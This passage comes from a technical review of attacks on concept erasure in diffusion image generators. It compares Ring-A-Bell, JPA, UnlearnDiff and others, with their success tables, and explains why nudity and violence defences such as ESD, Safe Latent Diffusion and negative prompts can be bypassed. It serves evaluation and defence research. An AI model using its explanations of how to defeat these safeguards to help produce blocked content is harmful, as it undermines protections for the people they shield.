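For violence, the odds rose almost eighteenfold on the unerased model. Among ESD, the SLD settings and the negative prompt, the largest rise was tenfold, on the negative prompt.

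The two measures therefore give different answers for the negative prompt and for nudity on ESD. The ratio is suitable if a defence blocks a fixed share of images, and the odds are suitable if it weakens the concept by a fixed amount in every image. Nobody knows which description fits these defences better, and the answer could differ from one defence to another.

A cleaner test would compare prompts that work equally well on the unerased model. If plain and attack prompts for a car both succeed 95% of the time on that model, but the attack prompts do much better on the erased model, the gain is less likely to come from the attack prompts being stronger requests. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) comes close to this design. The unerased model reproduced the target concepts in 96.1% of images from ordinary prompts and 95.0% from adversarial ones. With adversarial prompts instead of ordinary ones, the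 rate rose from 26.5% to 66.7% on ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% on another erasure method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE). As a fraction of the unerased model's rate, it rose from 0.28 to 0.70 on ESD and from 0.19 to 0.39 on UCE.

This is better evidence that prompts can get around an erasure than any rate in the Ring-A-Bell paper, although a ceiling effect is a concern here too. Two sets of prompts that both score about 95% could differ in how strongly they call for the erased concept.

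Ring-A-Bell's nearest equivalent is the car demonstration, where the original prompts already worked on the unerased model. However, the demonstration has only a few pictures.

### Random tokens as a control

Changing a prompt in any way can disturb an erasure that was fitted to particular words. To measure this effect, Ma and colleagues included an attack that adds randomly chosen characters. They used 142 nudity prompts from I2P, chosen by the method of Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, the paper that introduced UnlearnDiff. That white-box attack places a few tokens before the original prompt and keeps the prompt itself. Ma and colleagues set the length to seven tokens for all the baselines in this table, and the random one appears to follow the same layout:

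| Defence | No attack | Random | P4D | UnlearnDiff | JPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 10.56% | 38.03% | 45.86% | 51.00% | 67.16% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 66.90% | 96.47% | 97.74% | 96.48% | 97.01% |
| SLD-Max | 3.79% | 48.59% | 50.61% | 56.34% | 62.04% |
| SLD-Strong | 13.38% | 54.23% | 60.90% | 61.97% | 71.83% |
| SLD-Medium | 26.76% | 75.35% | 75.71% | 76.76% | 90.85% |
| Negative prompt | 12.09% | 33.33% | 36.43% | 38.02% | 64.79% |

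Random tokens do nearly as well as P4D and UnlearnDiff, the two attacks that use the target model's weights. On SLD-Medium, P4D beats random tokens by less than half a point and UnlearnDiff beats them by 1.4 points. JPA does much better than random tokens everywhere except on Forget-Me-Not, where two thirds of the prompts get through without any attack.

An early version of the paper left out Ring-A-Bell because the attack's code and data weren't available. The version Ma and colleagues published in 2025 includes it, in the Union setting with three searches per prompt. Ring-A-Bell scores 53.30% on ESD, against 38.03% for random tokens. Random tokens therefore account for 27 of the 43 points that Ring-A-Bell gains over no attack, and the concept vector and the search account for at most the other 15. On Forget-Me-Not, random tokens score slightly higher than Ring-A-Bell, at 96.47% against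 94.21%.

The two attacks may not have had the same number of tries, however. Ma and colleagues don't report how many random strings they tested per prompt, but their timings suggest more than one. The random attack took 29.08 minutes per prompt, a little longer than UnlearnDiff. Picking seven random tokens takes a fraction of a second, so the rest of the time most likely went into generating and checking images until one succeeded.

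A few retries would explain most of the random attack's success. If every prompt had an independent 10.56% chance of success on ESD at each try, the rate would pass 38% on the fifth. The same calculation gives three to six tries for Forget-Me-Not, SLD-Medium, SLD-Strong and the negative prompt, and about 17 for SLD-Max. Real prompts are less uniform, so the true numbers would be higher, but 29 minutes is enough time for far more tries.

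The meaning of the control depends on how many tries the random attack had. If it had one try per prompt, almost any change to the prompt undoes much of the erasure. If it had dozens, the control mainly shows that erased models still draw the concept occasionally, so a patient user will eventually see it. In that case, Ring-A-Bell did better with three prompts than the random attack did with dozens, without looking at the target model's images, which would count in its favour. Giving both attacks the same number of tries would settle the matter, but the paper gives too little detail to tell whether it did so.

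Some of the percentages also don't match a whole number of successes out of 142 prompts. Ring-A-Bell's 53.30%, for example, falls between 75 and 76 successes. JPA's 67.16% on ESD fits 90 successes out of 134, and P4D's 45.86% fits 61 out of 133, so Ma and colleagues may have dropped some prompts for some attacks. Counting JPA's eight apparently missing prompts as failures would lower its rate on ESD to 63.4% but wouldn't change the ranking.

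For violence, Ma and colleagues used 90 prompts, and the random attack succeeded on 83.33% to 100% of them, depending on the defence. JPA reached 93.10% to 100%. When random tokens succeed this often, the test can hardly distinguish between attacks and can't show that a concept vector for violence recovers anything.

On ESD, Ma and colleagues varied the strength of JPA's concept vector from 1 to 6, and the success rate moved between 59.15% and 67.16% without a trend. The number of added tokens mattered much more, as success rose from 22.48% with one token to 67.16% with seven. They didn't test a strength of zero, a baseline also missing for Ring-A-Bell.

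### One image per prompt

Hsu and colleagues generated only one image per prompt, which is a weak test because the starting noise alone can determine whether a concept appears. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports on IVO, an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged and searches for a starting noise that brings the concept back. IVO succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight existing erasure methods tested, and its average success rate across nine erased models was 70.42%.

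IVO searches for its noise, so a random seed would succeed much less often. Still, a prompt that fails with one seed may succeed with another, whether it is an original prompt or one produced by the attack. A table based on one seed records whether each prompt succeeded, but not how likely it was to succeed. Averaging over 95 prompts smooths out some of the variation between seeds, but the paper's results can't show whether Ring-A-Bell made certain prompts succeed reliably or gave many of them a modest chance.

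The obvious remedy is to generate several images per prompt. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) does this, with 50 prompts from each attack and ten images per prompt. It compares P4D and UnlearnDiff with RECORD, a white-box attack it introduces that replaces one token at a time. It does not rerun Ring-A-Bell.

With 500 images per result, the older attacks look much weaker than in their own papers. UnlearnDiff scored below "no attack" in 16 of the 30 combinations of concept and erased model, and P4D in 9. For nudity on ESD, the rate was 49.2% with no attack, 37.6% with P4D and 19.2% with UnlearnDiff. This is partly due to the design, because "no attack" is a plain request that names the concept, while P4D starts from random tokens and has to rediscover it.

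RECORD did succeed, and its test on Van Gogh's style has the control that the nudity results lack. When asked for the style, the unerased model produced it in 99.4% of images and ESD in 3.4%. RECORD's prompts raised ESD's rate to 64.0%. Most of this rise must be recovery, because the plain request almost always worked on the unerased model and almost never worked on ESD. Soft prompts optimised against the erased model reached 99.8%. An erased model can therefore retain nearly all of a concept, but RECORD needs the model's weights to recover it, while Ring-A-Bell works without them.

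*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes two ways to test for leftover knowledge without searching for prompts. In-painting removes part of a picture and has the erased model fill the gap, while partial diffusion completion has the model finish a half-denoised picture. Neither test depends on how strongly a prompt asks for the concept. However, the picture itself gives the model information about the concept. For example, a wheel and half a bonnet are a good hint that the picture should contain a car.

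### What the detectors count

Every rate above also depends on the detector's criterion for the concept. In the P4D comparison with the apparently swapped labels, P4D's rate on ESD was 21.05% under one nudity criterion and 66.31% under the other. On SLD-Max the rates were 12.63% and 71.58%. If both rows cover the same images, as they should, the choice of criterion changes the result more than most defences do.

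Papers also differ in how they set up the same detector. Hsu and colleagues ignored buttocks, which Ma and colleagues counted, and the early version of the JPA paper also counted bare male chests. Even so, the two teams got similar results on ESD, with 12.63% and 10.56% for the original prompts and 55.79% and 53.30% for Ring-A-Bell-Union. This gives some reassurance that the basic Ring-A-Bell result is repeatable, though their prompts came from overlapping sources and their lists of body parts differed.

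Beerens and colleagues replaced the detectors with one classifier for all concepts. It adds noise to a picture and checks which of several descriptions best helps Stable Diffusion 2.1 predict that noise. For painters and objects, there are about 50 wrong options besides the right one. For nudity there are only five options in total, one of them an empty description, so a wrong guess is far more likely to be nudity. This may partly explain why ESD scored 49.2% on nudity with no attack, four times the rate in the Ring-A-Bell paper. The prompts also named the concept openly, which may also have raised the rate.

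False alarms distort the ratios as well, because they add roughly the same amount to a low rate as to a high one. If a detector wrongly flags a share $a$ of harmless images and misses nothing, the corrected ratio is

$$\frac{r-a}{u-a}$$

where $r$ is the defended model's rate and $u$ the unerased model's. Schramowski and colleagues' estimate for Q16 on violence prompts was about 14%. With $a=0.14$, the violence ratio on SLD-Max no longer falls from 0.26 to 0.20 but edges up from 0.04 to 0.06, which means that SLD-Max blocked almost all of the violence both times. On ESD the ratio still falls, from 0.61 to 0.49. The negative prompt goes from 0.30 to 0.80, a larger rise than before the correction.

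People can catch errors that a detector makes consistently. For erased Flux models, a newer family of image generators, *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) had people rate recovered images from 1 to 5 and also used GPT-5 as a judge. A rating scale can also distinguish a faint trace of the concept from a full recovery, while a yes-or-no detector counts both as successes.

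## Why does a vector computed without the erased model work on it?

Ring-A-Bell's search uses only a text encoder, yet its prompts made several defended models draw nudity far more often. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to "implicit text-concept associations", links a generator may form between a concept and text that doesn't name it. They argue that current defences either train the generator to separate a concept from the words that name it or filter those words out. For cars, an implicit link might run through "traffic jam", or through a string of fragments that means nothing to a reader. A defence aimed at the name would leave these links in place, and a vector averaged over many contexts could pick them up.

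Hsu and colleagues offer this reasoning but did not test it directly. A direct test would compare their vector with the embedding of the concept's name alone. They also don't say where the links are in the model or why a defence would miss them.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is that the models share a text encoder. The models Hsu and colleagues tested all kept the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x, so a prompt that encodes to "car" in one does so in all of them. If this were the only reason, a prompt would work about equally well on every model that keeps the encoder and would fail on models whose encoder has changed.

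Another possible explanation is that erasure weakens as a prompt's embedding gets further from those of the prompts it was fitted to. Developers fit it to a few prompts, often just the concept's name. If this explanation is right, unusual embeddings should get through more often than plain requests, and fitting the erasure to more varied prompts should block more of them.

The vector may work against Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and negative prompts because these methods push each denoising step away from the unwanted text by only a limited amount. A prompt that expresses the concept strongly enough should overcome this push, so success should rise with the strength of the concept vector.

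Finally, the attack may work on models with filters because filters check words or finished images, and the vector isn't tied to either. If so, a prompt should pass a word filter whenever it lacks the listed words, and its image should pass an image checker whenever the checker doesn't cover the concept. This explanation doesn't apply to ESD, which has no filter.

### What the shared encoder explains

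*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Ring-A-Bell against several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tests include two painters' styles and four objects, with 50 prompts each, and so provide success rates for harmless concepts, which the Ring-A-Bell paper lacks. Receler, in the last column, is an erasure method that retrains the denoiser and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

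| Concept | Unerased, Ring-A-Bell | ESD, plain prompts | ESD, Ring-A-Bell | ESD, UnlearnDiff | Receler, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 88% | 4% | 12% | 36% | 0% |
| Picasso | 90% | 6% | 8% | 24% | not tested |
| Church | 94% | 16% | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| Parachute | 96% | 6% | 8% | 60% | 2% |
| Garbage truck | 94% | 6% | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Tench (a fish) | 78% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 0% |

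All three models in the table have the same encoder. Ring-A-Bell's prompts carry the concept, since the unerased model generates it 78% to 96% of the time. They succeed far less often on ESD and almost never on Receler. The shared encoder gives each denoiser the same encoding of a prompt, but the denoisers can respond to it differently.

Ring-A-Bell's results on ESD are also weaker overall than its nudity results suggest. Across all six concepts, plain prompts succeeded 19 times out of 300 and Ring-A-Bell's prompts 32 times, a difference that chance could nearly explain. UnlearnDiff, which uses the erased model's weights, succeeded 130 times. So a model erased with ESD retains much of what it seems to have lost, but a search that doesn't use the model finds only a small part of it.

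For nudity, Yin and colleagues list Ring-A-Bell's success rate as 26.06% on ESD, 1.10% on Receler and 0.00% on CPE, another method that retrains only the denoiser. They ran the ESD test themselves but took the other two figures from published results. The 1.10% probably comes from a different prompt set, because it doesn't match a whole number of successes out of their 142 prompts. The object and style rates for Receler are safer to compare, because Yin and colleagues measured those themselves.

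Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, provides some further evidence because it retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Ring-A-Bell succeeded against it on 5.63% of the nudity prompts, 6.93% of the violence prompts and none of the prompts for the six harmless concepts. The violence rate was 59.20% on Receler and 88.12% on ESD. The shared-encoder explanation predicts low rates on S-GRACE, but S-GRACE also trains against embeddings that a search has found to bring the concept back, so that training could be the cause instead.

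Yin and colleagues also report that other generators built on the same encoder can use the retrained version and inherit its erasure, so the same kind of transfer can help the defender. The choice of encoder matters to the attacker too. Ma and colleagues' attack, JPA, still worked with encoders trained only on text, but less often.

### How far does an erasure reach?

Petsiuk and Saenko turned the idea of local erasure into a formula. They write $g(c)$ for the guidance that a prompt $c$ gives in the erased model, which is the change it makes to the predicted noise, and $g^*(c)$ for the same thing in the original model. The erased model's guidance is a mixture:

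$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y_0+\big(1-\lambda(c)\big)\,g^*(c),\qquad \lambda(c)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|c-c_t|}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The target prompt is $c_t$, and $y_0$ is the guidance the developers trained the model to give there instead, such as the guidance for "bicycle" when the target is "car". The degree of modification is $\lambda$ (not the strength in JPA), and $\sigma$ sets how fast the modification fades with distance from the target. At the target, none of the original guidance remains. At a distance of $\sigma^2$ about 63% remains, and at $2\sigma^2$ about 86%. Petsiuk and Saenko square the distance in one figure caption, which would make the effect fade much faster further out.

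They hypothesize this because the training only corrects the model's output at the target. They don't measure $\lambda$, and their evidence is indirect. They erased 15 objects and characters, including churches, zebras and Snoopy, with Concept Ablation, ESD and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits the cross-attention weights with a direct formula. For each target, they generated images from 20 prompts with five random seeds and counted how many matched the target's name better than a chosen percentage of the unerased model's images.

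Their attack combines several prompts in one image, so that guidance from prompts far from the target replaces the guidance that erasure blocks. It brought back more of the erased objects than ordinary prompting did at every threshold. On ESD and UCE, it sometimes produced several matching images where ordinary prompting had produced none. Doubling Concept Ablation's training from 100 to 200 updates weakened the attack but did not stop it.

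These results fit the formula, but they show only that guidance far from the target survives well enough to be useful, which many other curves would also predict.

Petsiuk and Saenko don't apply the formula to Ring-A-Bell themselves. They say that prompt-search attacks exploit places near the target where the erasure generalised badly, whereas their own attack uses distant prompts. The formula is a smooth exponential curve with no such gaps. If it described the erasure exactly, the region near the target would be the worst place to attack. Their view therefore implies that Ring-A-Bell succeeds where the formula doesn't describe the erasure accurately.

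The formula could still help Ring-A-Bell in another way, because a strong concept vector can carry an embedding past the target. Suppose one number measures how much "car" an embedding contains, the erasure is centred on 1, $y_0$ is zero and $\sigma^2=1$. An embedding at 1 gets no car guidance. At 2, 63% of the original guidance survives, which gives 1.26. At 3, 86% survives, which gives 2.6. Under this model, increasing the vector's strength should help the attack a great deal.

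*AEGIS* (2026) introduces measurements closer to those needed to test the hypothesis. It defines distances between the noise predictions for a concept and its synonyms in the original model, for the same prompt before and after erasure, and for a concept's name and an adversarial prompt in the erased model. Plotting the before-and-after distance for prompts increasingly far from the target would show whether the edit fades.

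### What erasure changes inside the denoiser

A concept can disappear from the images because the denoiser has lost it or because the prompt no longer leads there. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the two cases destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance. They erased ten objects and three painters' styles with several methods and then looked for traces of each concept in different ways. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept:

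| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name as the prompt | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Embedding found by textual inversion | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| UnlearnDiff prompts | 26.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 6.5% |
| Original model runs the first 5 of 50 steps | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 1.1% |
| Extra noise at every step | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 2.67% |
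| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. The erasure withstands nearly every test, but the training also damages the model's other abilities. Models erased with UCE or either form of ESD respond to the concept's name almost as if the concept were gone, but they draw it again when something other than the name leads them to it. This result fits the local-erasure explanation, and it holds for harmless concepts that a classifier can recognise fairly reliably.

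The most surprising test changes neither the prompt nor the weights. Lu and colleagues add extra random noise after each denoising step, generate several images and keep the one that best matches the concept. Even samplers with the standard amount of noise brought the concept back in 13% to 21% of images, while a sampler without added noise almost never did. If random noise can partly bypass an erasure, some of Ring-A-Bell's success may come from disturbing the prompt rather than from the concept vector. The success of random tokens in Ma and colleagues' test also suggests this, although that attack may have had many tries.

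Lu and colleagues also tried in-painting, where the model fills in a missing part of a picture. For every erased model they tested, including the one trained with gradient ascent, the classifier found the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of images. But the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the model hadn't drawn, so this result is weak evidence of what the models retain. The scores for the filled-in part alone differ only slightly between methods.

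The two categories also have exceptions. With STEREO, a method built to resist adversarial prompts, the erased concept reappeared only 3.2% of the time when the original model ran the first five steps, but 21.2% of the time when it ran the first ten.

The test with the original model's first steps suggests that the early steps matter most. *Whispers in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar experiment that switched between the original and erased models partway through an image. It showed that erasure mainly disrupts the link from text to concept in the early steps and leaves the later steps largely intact.

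Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, briefly retrained erased models to see whether the concepts would return. A classifier recognised ten kinds of object in 74.88% of the original model's images and in 0.48% after ESD had erased them. About 200 training steps that reversed ESD's objective brought the rate back to 76.68%. For UCE, retraining raised the rate from 11.24% to 48.80%. (Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.03%, but the ten objects in their table average 48.80%.) Each recovery took under seven minutes on one graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress a concept without removing it.

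That conclusion needs a control that they don't report. Retraining can teach a model a new concept as well as restore one it already has, and one of their two procedures shows the model pictures of the object. After that procedure, the UCE model drew recognisable chain saws 98.5% of the time, compared with 77.25% for the original model, so it must have learned something from the pictures. For golf balls, the same procedure lowered the rate from 68.5% to 15%. The control would be to retrain a model that had never seen the object. If that model needed much longer than seven minutes to learn it, the fast recovery would be good evidence that the erased model still had the concept.

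Even with the control, recovery by retraining would show only that the concept is still in the weights. This wouldn't explain transfer, because Ring-A-Bell also needs a prompt that makes the erased model generate the concept, and the results on objects suggest that such prompts are hard to find without access to that model.

### Does a stronger vector do better?

Varying the strength should help tell the explanations apart. Limited force predicts that success on SLD and the negative prompt rises with strength, and Petsiuk and Saenko's formula, extended as above, predicts the same for ESD. The shared encoder makes no such prediction. Hsu and colleagues varied the strength with 38 tokens for nudity and 77 for violence, without the safety checker:

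| Concept | Strength | Unerased model | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | SLD-Medium | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2 | 81.05% | 31.58% | 32.63% | 52.63% | 84.21% | 27.37% |
| Nudity | 2.5 | 88.42% | 24.21% | 28.42% | 56.84% | 86.32% | 35.79% |
| Nudity | 3 | 87.37% | 29.47% | 32.63% | 64.21% | 88.42% | 28.42% |
| Nudity | 3.5 | 88.42% | 28.42% | 29.47% | 60% | 90.53% | 28.42% |
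| Violence | 4 | 93.6% | 50.4% | 16% | 36.4% | 68% | 66% |
| Violence | 4.5 | 94% | 52% | 16.8% | 41.6% | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Violence | 5 | 96.4% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 46.4% | 77.2% | 73.2% |
| Violence | 5.5 | 96.4% | 54% | 19.2% | 50% | 76.4% | 80% |

The violence results roughly match what limited force would predict. From the lowest strength to the highest, the number of images flagged as violent, out of 250, rose from 165 to 200 on the negative prompt and from 91 to 125 on SLD-Strong. Both rises are too large to be due to chance. The rise on ESD, from 126 to 135, could easily be chance. The small rise on SLD-Max is weak evidence either way, because the rates there are close to the detector's false-alarm rate.

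The nudity results don't follow this pattern. Success on the negative prompt was no higher at strength 3.5 than at 2, give or take one image. Success on SLD-Medium rose steadily, but only from 80 to 86 of 95 images. Success on ESD showed no upward trend, although it should have risen if ESD's effect faded with distance from the target and greater strength meant greater distance.

However, raising the strength may not have increased the distance. If the search can't find text as extreme as the soft prompt, the hard prompts may hardly change as the strength increases. The unerased model's results are some evidence of this. Its nudity rate rose between strengths of 2 and 2.5 and then stayed the same, although a rate near 90% can't rise much further. The distances between the hard prompts and their targets would show whether this happened, but Hsu and colleagues don't report them.

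JPA's success rate also barely changed between strengths of 1 and 6. Ma and colleagues don't name the model they attacked in this test, but the success rate at their usual strength of 3 matches their result on ESD. The improvement they describe as strength rises to a threshold is about three percentage points, or four images, which could be due to chance.

JPA's flat results may be due more to its search than to ESD. JPA matches only the direction of the target embedding, which changes less and less as the strength grows. For the beach prompt (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and the car vector (0, 0.9, −0.05), the cosine similarity is 0.94 between the targets at strengths 1 and 3, and 0.99 between those at 3 and 6. Doubling the strength from 3 to 6 therefore barely changes what the search has to match.

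The detector also misses part of any effect because it only gives a yes or no. In an example from Ma and colleagues, more of the concept appears in the picture as the strength rises.

### Defence by defence

**ESD.** The formula for cross-attention suggests another reason for the flat results. ESD-x retrains matrices such as $W_K$, which turns the text embedding into keys. If training changes this matrix by $\Delta W_K$, the keys for a soft prompt $f(P)+\eta\,\hat c$ change by

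$$\Delta W_K\,f(P)+\eta\,\Delta W_K\,\hat c$$

The second term grows in proportion to the strength $\eta$, so in this layer the edit doesn't fade as the embedding moves away from the target. The attack's success should therefore depend on whether training changed how the layer treats the direction of the concept vector. Raising the strength shouldn't help much in either case, because the edit scales with the strength if training covered that direction, and the concept gets through even at low strength if it didn't.

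This explanation is an inference from the formula, and it can only be part of the answer because the rest of the denoiser is not linear. It fits the violence results if Hsu and colleagues used ESD-x there, as their description suggests. It doesn't apply to ESD-u, which they probably used for nudity. ESD-u leaves the cross-attention matrices unchanged, so every prompt gives the same keys and values as in the original model. The edit instead changes how the other layers process the picture.

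The linear picture also suggests where Hsu and colleagues' "implicit associations" might be. The training covers the direction of the concept's name, but a vector averaged over 50 scenes may include parts that the name lacks, such as what sentences about cars have in common besides the word "car". The edited matrices would leave those parts nearly unchanged.

**Concept Ablation.** For nudity and violence, which the method had not removed, the attack only needs a prompt that works on ordinary Stable Diffusion. The method did remove Van Gogh's style. Petsiuk and Saenko's comparison of 100 and 200 updates suggests that the attack succeeds on that style partly because a short training run leaves the erasure incomplete. In their formula, $\lambda$ may be below 1 even at the target, in which case some of the original guidance survives in every prompt.

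**Safe Latent Diffusion.** SLD subtracts a correction from the prompt's guidance at each step. Suppose that, along the direction of the concept, the unwanted text has a guidance of 1 and the user's prompt has a guidance of $p$. If the correction has a cap of 1, as Schramowski and colleagues describe, it can remove at most 1, apart from a momentum term that can add to it. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the push towards the concept is then

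$$7.5\,(p-1)$$

A prompt with $p=1$ gets no push, and one with $p=2$ gets a push of 7.5, the same as an ordinary request for the concept gets without SLD. A prompt that overstates the concept can therefore overcome a correction designed for an ordinary prompt.

The threshold that protects harmless prompts may also help the attack. A prompt that pushes the latent in the same direction as the unwanted text, but further, could exceed the threshold in some elements, which would switch off the correction where the concept is strongest. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

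The warm-up period gives the attack a third way to work. SLD-Medium leaves the first ten steps uncorrected, and Lu and colleagues found that five steps by the original model were often enough to bring back a concept that ESD or UCE had erased. These uncorrected steps could explain much of the gap between Ring-A-Bell's nudity results on SLD-Medium and SLD-Max. The two settings also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would change only the warm-up.

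**Negative prompts.** A negative prompt works from the first step, with no threshold and no cap. Under the same simplification, the push towards the concept is

$$1+7.5\,(p-1)$$

At $p=0.5$ this is −2.75, so the picture moves away from the concept. At $p=2$ it is 8.5, so the picture moves toward it. The defence switches from repelling the concept to producing it within a narrow range of $p$. Beyond that range, every increase in $p$ is multiplied by 7.5, which matches the steady climb for violence.

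The flat results for nudity may mean that most of the prompts never reached that range. The wording of the negative prompt could also matter. Hsu and colleagues used six near-synonyms for nudity, while their eight words for violence covered several kinds of harm. A single embedding of all eight may steer the model away from each kind less strongly, which would help explain why Ring-A-Bell got past the violence version much more often than the nudity version.

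The genetic search and PeZ aimed at the same soft prompt for nudity, yet PeZ did worse against ESD and better against the negative prompt, so their prompts must differ in ways that affect one defence and not another. This suggests that no single number, whether distance or strength, can explain the results on all four defences.

### Why filters are a separate case

Although the concept vector isn't tied to particular words, Ma and colleagues found that an unrestricted search for prompts tends to pick highly sensitive words because they lie closest to the concept. A word filter can therefore catch some of the prompts.

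Computing the vector without images does not help the attack get past an image checker. Whether Ring-A-Bell's images passed Stable Diffusion's checker depended mostly on which concepts the checker covers, and the same images would face the same check however they were produced.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing tests change several things at once. A better experiment would use a harmless concept that a classifier recognises well, such as cars. It would feed soft prompts straight to the denoiser, with no search step, so that changing the strength changes what the model receives. It would test strengths from zero to well beyond the usual range, with several seeds per prompt, on the unerased model, ESD-x, ESD-u, SLD and a negative prompt.

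For the erased models, the researchers could then calculate the degree of modification instead of assuming its shape. Petsiuk and Saenko note that their equation can be solved for it. The best fit is

$$\lambda(c)=\frac{\big\langle g^*(c)-g(c),\;g^*(c)-y_0\big\rangle}{\lVert g^*(c)-y_0\rVert^2}$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. If erasure is local, $\lambda$ should fall as the soft prompt moves away from the target. If the linear picture of cross-attention is right, $\lambda$ on ESD-x should depend mainly on direction and stay roughly constant as the strength grows. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the prompt. Measuring $\lambda$ separately for early and late steps would also show when the erasure acts. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) supports that kind of test, arguing that audits of concept erasure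 should examine generative dynamics.

Two further comparisons would isolate the remaining causes. To test the shared encoder, researchers could run the same hard prompts on a model with a retrained encoder, then again with the original encoder put back. If the prompts fail with the retrained encoder and work with the original, the retrained encoder stopped them. To test limited force, they could vary the size of SLD's correction and see whether the strength needed for half the pictures to contain a car rises with it. ESD applies no correction while the model runs, so it should have no such threshold.

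## Does it carry over to models with other text encoders and to commercial services?

Ring-A-Bell finds its prompts with CLIP ViT-L/14, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x. Nearly all the erased models discussed so far use that encoder, but many newer generators don't. An attacker who moves a prompt to a model with a different encoder carries over only the text, not its embedding, so the prompt can work only if the new encoder gives the text a similar meaning. Any encoder trained on enough English should represent "Buick" as a car, but a string of fragments that happens to be near "car" in one encoder may not be near it in another.

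### Searching with the wrong encoder

Ma and colleagues tested this by running JPA's search with BERT or T5 instead of CLIP. BERT is a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and T5 is a language model trained on many kinds of text task. Neither was trained on images.

| Search method | Success rate | Distance from reference images (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| JPA with CLIP | 67.17% | 131.11 |
| JPA with T5 | 48.66% | 168.56 |
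| JPA with BERT | 40.92% | 161.29 |
| Random tokens | 38.03% | 150.37 |

Ma and colleagues don't name the model they attacked here, but the CLIP row matches their nudity result on ESD in both columns, so the last row, which I took from the same ESD results, is the right comparison. They conclude that JPA works with arbitrary text encoders and that its success rate falls only slightly. But its advantage over random tokens falls from 29 points with CLIP to 11 with T5 and 3 with BERT. With 142 prompts, 3 points is about four prompts, so the BERT result shows little or no transfer. The T5 result may show some, but it could also be due to chance.

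The image distances support the same conclusion. They were higher, and so worse, for the prompts found with T5 and BERT than for random tokens.

The comparison could be unfair to BERT and T5 if the random attack had more tries per prompt, as its running time suggests. On the other hand, JPA only adds a prefix to the starting prompt, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their starting prompts already had unsafe meanings. Success fell when they started from entirely safe prompts. So some of the success with every encoder comes from words already in the starting prompt.

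### Moving between two versions of CLIP

The best evidence that a prompt can cross from one encoder to another uses harmless objects. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, introduced MMP-Attack, which adds four tokens to the end of a prompt such as "a photo of a bird" so that the generator draws, say, a car and no bird. (The Yang behind MMA-Diffusion is a different researcher.) The search uses only CLIP, and it looks for the suffix $s_a$ that solves

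$$\max_{s_a}\ \cos(v,\,v_{\text{image}})+w\,\cos(v,\,v_{\text{text}})$$

Here $v$ is CLIP's summary vector for the prompt with the suffix, $v_{\text{text}}$ is its vector for the phrase "a photo of a car", and $v_{\text{image}}$ is its vector for a picture of a car. The weight $w$ sets how much the text target counts. CLIP puts texts and images in the same space, so the search can compare a prompt with a picture without generating an image.

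Yang and colleagues used five objects (car, dog, person, bird and knife), which gives 20 pairs of an original object and a target. They found one suffix per pair and generated 100 images with each. An object detector then checked whether the original object had gone and whether the target had appeared. They ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and again on 2.1, whose CLIP encoder is different, and tried each set of suffixes on the other model:

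| Suffixes found on | Tested on | Original object gone | Original gone and target present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 92.0% | 81.8% |
| 1.4 | 2.1 | 72.3% | 50.4% |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 2.1 | 1.4 | 71.3% | 66.8% |

The last column measures full success. Four random tokens scored 0.1% on version 1.4 and 0.6% on 2.1, so the transferred suffixes did far better than chance. They also beat MMA-Diffusion and QF-Attack, which Yang and colleagues adapted to this task and ran with the right encoder. The averages cover 2,000 images but only 20 suffixes, so a few unusually strong or weak suffixes could shift them noticeably.

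The attack probably transfers through words that both encoders can interpret. Yang and colleagues allowed only whole English words and removed the 20 tokens closest to the target's name, but the search still found related words, such as "buick" for a car. Other suffixes depended on a combination of tokens. In one, adding any of the four tokens alone left the original car in the picture, but adding all four turned it into a bird. Suffixes like this one may be more specific to the encoder, which would explain some of the loss in transfer, but the published averages don't separate the two kinds.

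This experiment differs from Ring-A-Bell's in two ways. Neither model had anything erased, so the suffixes only had to elicit an object that both models readily generate. Both encoders were also versions of CLIP, trained in the same way to match captions with images. BERT and T5 differ from CLIP much more than versions of CLIP differ from each other.

### What the same paper found about CLIP's text space

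Yang and colleagues chose an image as the target because CLIP's text embeddings don't reliably group prompts by subject. They had ChatGPT write 100 sentence templates and filled each with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person". The text embeddings of the 400 prompts mixed the four subjects together, so two prompts with the same template but different animals can be closer than two prompts about the same animal. The CLIP embeddings of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from these prompts formed a separate cluster for each subject.

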